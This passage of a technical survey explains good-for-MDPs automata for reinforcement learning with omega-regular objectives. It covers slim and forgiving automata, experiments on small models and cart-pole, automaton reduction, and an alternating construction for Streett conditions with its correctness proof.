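In the second gap, GFM automata are exponentially smaller than deterministic and good-for-games ones. Suppose the pattern "a 1, then n−1 further bits, then $" must occur infinitely often. A GFM automaton with n+2 states lets the agent start counting at any 1. If $ does not arrive on time, the automaton returns to its waiting state and the agent can try again. In an end-component where the pattern keeps occurring, the agent will, with probability 1, succeed infinitely often. A deterministic Büchi automaton cannot retry in this way, so it has to remember the recent bits, which takes at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. For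 n = 20, the GFM automaton has 22 states and the deterministic one has at least 524,288. Good-for-games Büchi automata are at most quadratically smaller than deterministic ones, so they also need exponentially many states for this language, at least in proportion to 2^(n/2).

### What helps an agent learn

Early in training, an agent chooses almost at random, both in the environment and in the automaton. If random choices rarely lead to acceptance, good behaviour earns no reward for the agent to learn from. Hahn and colleagues name three properties that help.

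An automaton is easier to learn with when its states have few successors. If acceptance requires k correct choices in a row, each among b equally likely options, a random agent succeeds with probability b⁻ᵏ. For five choices, that is 1/32 with two options each and 1/100,000 with ten.

A *cautious* automaton offers fewer choices on the same input, so the agent has fewer chances to choose wrongly. The slim automaton for FG a is more cautious than the original because it does not allow the jump until the second a.

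A forgiving automaton lets the agent recover from a wrong choice. Limit-deterministic automata are often unforgiving because the agent must commit to one part of the formula when it jumps.

In the extended version of the paper, Hahn and colleagues illustrate each property with a small model. The first model, "milk", is a counter that falls from 12 to 0 and stays there. It has only one action, so the agent controls only the automaton. The labels p0 to p3 mean the counter is above 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and p4 means it is 0. The paper prints the property as a conjunction, "FG pᵢ for every i", which no run can satisfy because p0 and p4 contradict each other. The intended property must be the disjunction "FG pᵢ for some i", which also gives the reported automaton sizes of 7 states for the limit-deterministic automaton and 275 for the slim one.

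With the same training settings, the agent learned the optimal strategy with the 275-state automaton but failed with the 7-state one, because the smaller automaton gives it more wrong choices. To succeed, the agent must wait until the counter reaches 0 and then commit to p4. While the counter is above 3, the small automaton also allows jumps to p0, p1, p2 and p3, all of which eventually fail. If the automaton reads every value from 12 down to 1, an agent that picks uniformly among the available transitions avoids all the wrong jumps about once in 47 million attempts. The 275-state slim automaton gives it two options at each of 11 values, so it makes every choice correctly once in 2,048 attempts.

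In "oddChocolates", the agent takes chocolates one at a time from five bowls of 12, and the total must eventually stay odd forever. Each chocolate switches the total between even and odd, so the agent has to reach an odd total and then keep picking an empty bowl. The usual limit-deterministic automaton has 3 states and lets the agent jump whenever the total is odd. The slim automaton has 4 states and requires two odd totals in a row, which cannot happen until the agent has emptied a bowl and picked it again. The agent learned reliably with the 4-state automaton but not with the 3-state one.

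In the third model, "forgiveness", early observations are misleading about how to satisfy the property FG x ∨ GF y. In one branch, the agent sees x for about 50 steps on average, after which it can satisfy only GF y. In the other, it sees y for about as long, after which it can satisfy only FG x. With the limit-deterministic automaton, an agent that commits based on this early evidence cannot recover. Hahn and colleagues built a forgiving automaton by hand, in which the agent can guess FG x any number of times and still succeed through GF y, and they used AEC simulation to prove that it is GFM. With the slim automaton, an agent that wrongly expects GF y can still switch to FG x, but it cannot switch back if FG x turns out to be wrong. The slim automaton's results were between those of the other two.

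Minimising the number of states may therefore make learning harder. The milk and chocolate examples are good evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it does. Hahn and colleagues designed the models to show the effect and kept the training settings fixed, so learning with the smaller automata might have succeeded under other settings.

### The cart-pole study

Hahn and colleagues also compared automata on a standard control problem, in which the agent moves a cart along a track to balance a pole. The property was (FG x ∨ GF y) ∧ G safe, where "safe" means the pole stays up and the cart stays on the track. On the left two thirds of the track, the label alternates between x and y at every step. The right third is always labelled y, but the cart has to cross a barrier to get there and fails with probability 1/3. Crossing is an unnecessary risk, because y already occurs infinitely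 often if the cart stays on the left.

They trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a neural network in small steps, and used the same settings for three automata:

| Automaton | States |
|---|---|
| Limit-deterministic | 4 |
| Slim | 8 |
| Forgiving, built by hand | 4 |

The published version plots the mean reward over a million time steps, averaged over ten runs; the preprint used three. From these learning curves, Hahn and colleagues conclude that the choice of automaton matters for reinforcement learning, and write that slim automata can compete even with optimised limit-deterministic ones. They report no numerical success rates or statistical tests.

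The comparison between the two 4-state automata is useful because it holds the number of states constant, but it covers only one task, one learning algorithm and one group of settings. The forgiving automaton was also designed for this kind of property by people who knew which mistakes the agent was likely to make. An engineer with a different formula would need a general method for building such automata, which the paper leaves to future work.

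### Making an existing automaton smaller

Size still matters, because the product has up to one copy of the environment for each automaton state. Finding the smallest GFM automaton is hard, however. Schewe and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a GFM Büchi automaton has an equivalent one with at most two states. Weinhuber and colleagues, in work presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, instead gave a polynomial-time reduction that often removes many states without guaranteeing a minimum. It has four steps:

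1. Number the successors of each state and add the number to the letter. In a slim automaton, for example, "a, 1" could mean "read a and continue" and "a, 2" could mean "read a and promote". The automaton is now deterministic, and the agent picks the number along with its action in the MDP. The product is the same as before.
2. Treat the accepting transitions as rejecting ones. This gives a deterministic co-Büchi automaton for the complement of the language from step 1.
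3. Minimise this automaton with an algorithm by Abu Radi and Kupferman, which finds a smallest good-for-games co-Büchi automaton in polynomial time.
4. Turn the rejecting transitions back into accepting ones, and let a random draw choose among the successors that step 3 has introduced. The result accepts every word with probability either 0 or 1, and it recognises the language from step 1 again.

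This indirect construction works because the known minimisation algorithm applies to good-for-games co-Büchi automata. These automata cannot express every omega-regular objective, but the numbers added in step 1 overcome this limit. The agent still makes the original automaton's choices by picking numbers, and the random draws decide only the new choices.

Weinhuber and colleagues tested the method on formulas from the literature, starting from automata built by Owl and from their own implementation of the slim construction. These are the largest cases they list for each pattern:

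| Pattern | Owl | Owl, reduced | Slim | Slim, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a followed by b exactly 8 steps later, infinitely often | 256 | 256 | 257 | 130 |
| At least one of 6 signals keeps changing | 25 | 14 | 129 | 66 |
| Every message leads to a timely acknowledgement | 261 | 21 | 1,277 | 146 |
| One fixed sequence of nested events | 13 | 9 | 127 | 54 |
| Nested "until" conditions, depth 6 | 433 | 249 | 1,425 | 753 |
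| Nested goals plus a recurring sequence, length 8 | 137 | 138 | 138 | 59 |

The reduction shrank every slim automaton in the table, usually by about half or more. Its effect on Owl's automata ranged from no change to a cut of more than 90%, except in the last row, where it added a state because it makes the rejecting sink explicit. Most reductions took less than a second, but reducing the slim automata for the six signals and for the nested "until" conditions took 128 and 163 seconds.

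Weinhuber and colleagues measured states and running time but did not train any agents. Given the milk and chocolate examples, we cannot assume that the reduced automata are easier to learn with. Step 1 may even undo cautiousness, because the method has to complete the automaton by giving every number a transition in every state, and a number that used to be unavailable can then lead to a rejecting sink. A planner that knows the MDP avoids that number, but a learner has to discover that choosing it is a mistake unless the engineer blocks it.

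They also give a direct construction for formulas GF φ, where φ is a co-safety formula, meaning that whenever φ holds, a finite stretch of the run is enough to show it. Such formulas are common in reinforcement learning, and they cite Jackermeier and Abate's *DeepLTL* (2025), on training agents for many LTL tasks, as an example. The construction starts from a nondeterministic automaton on finite words that recognises when φ has been fulfilled, and adds a transition from every state back to the initial state on every letter, so that the agent can abandon an attempt at any time. When an attempt succeeds, the automaton returns to the initial state through an accepting transition.

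The automaton is GFM because random choices keep starting new attempts, and if the word satisfies the formula, infinitely many of them succeed with probability 1. Its size is at most exponential in the length of φ, whereas the usual constructions can be doubly exponential. For "a followed by b exactly 10 steps later, infinitely often", it has 11 states, while Owl's automaton has 1,024 and the slim one has 514, both after reduction. For the changing signals, the direct automaton is mainly faster to build. With nine signals, it has 19 states and takes 0.23 seconds, while Owl's reduced automaton has 20 and takes about 38 seconds.

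The 11-state automaton has few successors and is forgiving, since an agent that gives up an attempt loses only time. But an agent that chooses at random must decide ten times in a row not to start over, so it completes an attempt with probability 1/1,024 even when b follows. A deterministic automaton for the same formula would need far more states, but the agent would have no such choices to learn.

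## Specifications that join many recurring conditions: alternating automata

Many tasks combine several requirements that must all hold in the long run. For example, a robot may have to keep serving every type of request that keeps arriving. Streett conditions express such tasks naturally but are much harder to turn into a GFM Büchi automaton than the Rabin conditions from the first section.

A Rabin condition has k pairs of red and green sets, and for at least one pair, the run must visit the green set infinitely often and the red set only finitely often. A Streett condition uses the same kind of pairs, but for every pair, the run must visit the green set infinitely often or the red set only finitely often.

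A Streett pair means "if red occurs infinitely often, green must too". Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata*, name three places where such conditions arise. The first is strong fairness, which Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2019) describe in *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs*. If a type of request occurs infinitely often, the matching grant must too, so each type of request adds one Streett pair.

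Another source is GR(1), a common format for specifying reactive systems. A GR(1) objective requires that if certain assumptions about the environment all recur, certain guarantees must all recur. An automaton can go through the assumptions in turn and mark each completed round red, and do the same for the guarantees in green. Each GR(1) objective then needs one pair, so a conjunction of ten objectives needs ten pairs.

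Streett conditions also arise when an agent must minimise the probability of satisfying a Rabin condition, for instance because a Rabin automaton describes behaviour to avoid. A run violates the Rabin condition if, for every pair, red recurs or green does not. This is a Streett condition with the two colours swapped.

A strategy can need memory to satisfy several Streett pairs together. Suppose a robot must visit each of three rooms infinitely often. It can enter any of them from a hall, and each room leads back to the hall through a corridor. The automaton records only the last label, so the product is in the same state whenever the robot returns to the hall, and a deterministic strategy without memory would choose the same room every time.

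### The easy case: Rabin automata

A deterministic Rabin automaton with k pairs has a simple translation into a GFM Büchi automaton, made of k+1 copies of the original and one rejecting sink. The run starts in copy 0, which has no accepting states. At any step the agent may jump to copy i, guessing that the run will satisfy pair i. In copy i, the green states of pair i are accepting, and a red state leads to the sink. A Rabin automaton with 100 states and ten pairs becomes a Büchi automaton with 1,101 states.

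The automaton is GFM because the agent can wait in copy 0 until it reaches an end-component where it can succeed, then jump to the copy for a pair it can satisfy there.

This also works for the example where direct Rabin rewards failed, "eventually only a's, or eventually only b's". "Always a" and "always b" are now good strategies in different copies. An agent that mixes the letters after jumping ends up in the sink with probability 1, so the mixture is no longer optimal under the ζ rule.

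### Why Streett automata cost more

A Rabin condition needs only one satisfied pair, so one guess is enough. A Streett condition requires every pair to hold, and a nondeterministic automaton has to account for two ways each pair can do so, either because red stops or because green recurs. Ten pairs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. In the worst case, turning a deterministic Streett automaton with n states and k pairs into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton takes n·2^Θ(k) states, where the exponent Θ(k) is proportional to k. This holds whether or not the result has to be GFM. Cai and Zhang (2011), in *Tight Upper Bounds for Streett and Parity Complementation*, cite a similar worst case in which the Streett automaton's numbers of states and pairs are both proportional to n and the Büchi automaton needs 2ⁿ states.

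Hahn and colleagues also state that translating Streett automata into nondeterministic Rabin automata takes exponentially many states. But according to Boker's comparison of translations between the two types, the number of states grows only quadratically, and the exponential growth is in the acceptance condition.

One can also build a GFM automaton for each requirement and combine them. In *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that running two GFM Büchi automata together and waiting for each to accept in turn gives a GFM automaton for their intersection. The combined automaton has twice the product of their state counts, so combining ten two-state automata this way gives up to 524,288 states.

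The number of choices can grow too. If 42 of the requirements have the form "from some point on", the agent may face 2⁴² choices in one step. De Giacomo and colleagues avoid this by having the agent make the guesses one at a time, which leaves two choices per step but multiplies the number of states by 42.

### A game of challenges

The 2022 construction adds an opponent who tests one pair at a time. In an alternating automaton, an accepting player chooses the successor of some states and a rejecting player chooses the successor of the others. The automaton accepts a word if the rejecting player cannot force a rejecting run. In the product with an MDP, the accepting player also chooses the actions. PSyn is now the highest probability of acceptance that the accepting player can guarantee against every strategy of the rejecting player, and GFM still means that PSyn equals PSem on every finite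 MDP.

For a deterministic Streett automaton, the game has these rules:

1. The run starts in an original copy with no accepting transitions. At any step, the accepting player may declare that he has reached an end-component in which he can satisfy every pair. The run then moves to copy 0.
2. When the run enters a red state of pair i, the rejecting player may challenge that pair by moving to copy i. She thereby claims that the run will never visit its green set again.
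3. The challenge stays open until the run enters a green state of pair i, unless she withdraws it or replaces it with another permitted challenge.
4. After the declaration, a transition is accepting if it changes copies or stays in copy 0.

The rejecting player loses if she keeps making new challenges, or if she stops with none open, because the run then contains infinitely many accepting transitions. She wins if the accepting player never declares, or if the run never meets her last challenge.

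There are k+2 copies: the original, copy 0 and one for each pair. With n = 100 and k = 10, the resulting automaton has at most 1,200 states. The construction does not shrink the Streett automaton, which may already be large if it tracks many formulas.

The property "infinitely many a's and infinitely many b's" gives a small example. A Streett automaton for it can use two states that remember the last letter. One pair requires a to recur if b does, and the other requires b to recur if a does. After the declaration, the rejecting player has these options (leaving out withdrawals, which never help her):

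| Open challenge | Next letter is a | Next letter is b |
|---|---|---|
| None | No challenge, or demand a b | No challenge, or demand an a |
| Demand for an a | Met; no challenge, or demand a b | Still open |
| Demand for a b | Still open | Met; no challenge, or demand an a |

Only the two "still open" moves are non-accepting. Suppose the word begins a, b, b, a, b and the accepting player declares on the first letter. On the second letter, the rejecting player demands an *a*, which is an accepting move. The third letter leaves the demand open. The fourth letter meets it, and the rejecting player then demands a *b*, which is again an accepting move. The fifth letter meets that demand.

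If an environment writes each letter with probability 1/2, a demand lasts two letters on average, and every demand is met with probability 1. If only b's follow from some point on, a demand for an *a* made after that point is never met. The automaton has at most eight states, and a run can reach six of them.

### Why the probabilities agree

With a nondeterministic automaton, PSyn can be too low but never too high. With an alternating automaton it can also be too high, because the agent sees the rejecting player's choices and can adapt its actions to them. Suppose the rejecting player must choose, on the first letter, between "the third letter is a" and "the third letter is b". No word satisfies both conditions, so PSem is 0. But an agent that controls the third letter can satisfy whichever condition the rejecting player chose, so PSyn is 1. The correctness proof therefore has to show both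 that PSyn is not too low and that it is not too high.

The first half shows that PSyn is at least PSem. The agent follows an optimal finite-memory strategy for the Streett automaton. With probability 1, the run reaches a part of the product that it never leaves. If the Streett condition holds there, the agent declares and continues with the same strategy. Then, for every pair whose red states occur in that part, a green state there recurs with probability 1, so the run meets every challenge, whatever the rejecting player does.

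The second half shows that PSyn is at most PSem. The agent's strategy in the game depends on which challenge is open, but the real environment has no challenges, so Hahn and colleagues use the history of the run instead. They call a copy of a state "good" if the agent is as likely to win from it as from the original copy, which always offers the best chance. Among the good copies that can arise under its strategy, the agent acts as if it were in the one whose green set it visited longest ago.

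Suppose the agent settles in a part of the product where the Streett condition fails, so that for some pair i, red recurs and green does not. The rejecting player could have challenged pair i at one of its red states. Because the agent's strategy is optimal against every reply, copy i must be good too. Once every green set that still recurs has been visited again, the agent follows copy i, or another copy whose green set it visited even longer ago. It then keeps following a single copy whose green set never recurs.

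In the game, the rejecting player would win from there by leaving the challenge open, so the agent's probability of winning is 0. Because the copy is good, the probability from the original copy is also 0. The agent therefore fails only where it had no chance of winning the game, and playing without an opponent does not lower its probability of winning.

### Where the memory goes

In the hall example, the agent can learn to go to room i whenever the open challenge concerns room i. After training, it tracks the order in which it last visited the three rooms and acts as if the challenge concerned the one visited longest ago. The robot then visits the rooms in rotation.

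For k pairs there are up to k! orders, which is 6 for three pairs and 3,628,800 for ten. A deterministic strategy may need this record, but the learner does not. If the 100-state Streett automaton stored the record during training, it could have about 363 million states, compared with 1,200 for the alternating automaton. The record is small, since one order of ten pairs fits into 22 bits. Hahn and colleagues add that the record often needs to cover only the parts of the product where the run might stay forever, and only the pairs that matter there.

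An agent can choose actions at random instead of keeping a record. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) notes that on finite MDPs, optimal strategies for Streett conditions can be either deterministic with finite memory or randomized without memory. The robot, for example, could choose each room with probability 1/3. In general, though, an agent that randomizes this way has to know which actions keep it inside a suitable end-component.

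### Why the automaton is not good for games

The construction relies on the environment being an MDP. One example is the property "finitely many a's" over the letters a and b. A Streett automaton for it needs one pair, whose red state means that the last letter was a and whose green set is empty.

An adversary who chooses the letters can exploit the declaration just as Adam exploited the jump in the automaton for FG a. He writes b's until the accepting player declares, then one *a*, then b's forever. The word satisfies the property, but the rejecting player can issue a challenge at the *a* that the run can never meet. The accepting player also loses by never declaring, because the original copy has no accepting transitions.

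*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* points out that the same weakness makes the automaton unsuitable for general models that give only a range for each probability, because these models can encode stochastic games.

### What it costs to learn with a second player

The smaller automaton turns the learning problem from an MDP into a two-player game. The ζ rule still supplies the reward, but the rejecting player now tries to minimise the return. Both players have optimal strategies that need no memory, and the learner must learn good choices for both. If the rejecting player rarely challenges one of the rooms during training, the agent may never learn to go there.

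Using the learned strategy is also difficult because, in the proof, a copy is good if its winning probability exactly equals that of the original copy, while a learner has only estimates. An engineer would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. If the tolerance is too strict, the agent may ignore a copy it should follow, and if it is too loose, the agent may follow one from which it is less likely to succeed.

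*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for learning in such games, with two-player versions of Q-learning and two related algorithms. In one example, a player on a small grid with walls and a trap has to get at least five squares away from a pursuer infinitely often. The tool learned a strategy that mostly moves away from the pursuer. Version 1.0 accepts Rabin or Streett conditions with only one pair, so it cannot take a Streett automaton with ten pairs directly.

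The 2022 paper reports no learning experiments, and no one appears to have implemented or tested the alternating construction since. Later work uses other methods. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) builds its rewards from GFM Büchi automata. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) designs a reward for a Streett pair so that the value function of a strategy already found can certify that the strategy satisfies the pair with probability 1. The first version of this reward requires knowing in which sets of states the strategy can stay forever.

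If the MDP is known, an algorithm can handle Streett conditions without a second player. It finds the largest end-components and checks whether each contains a grant for every type of request that occurs in it. If a grant is missing, the algorithm removes the states with that request and searches what remains. The agent then only has to reach an end-component that passes. Chatterjee and colleagues gave a randomised version that decides whether the agent can satisfy the condition with probability 1, in expected time nearly proportional to the size of the MDP and the list of pairs. A learner that estimates the transitions, as ω-PAC does, could use the same method once it has learned which transitions are possible.
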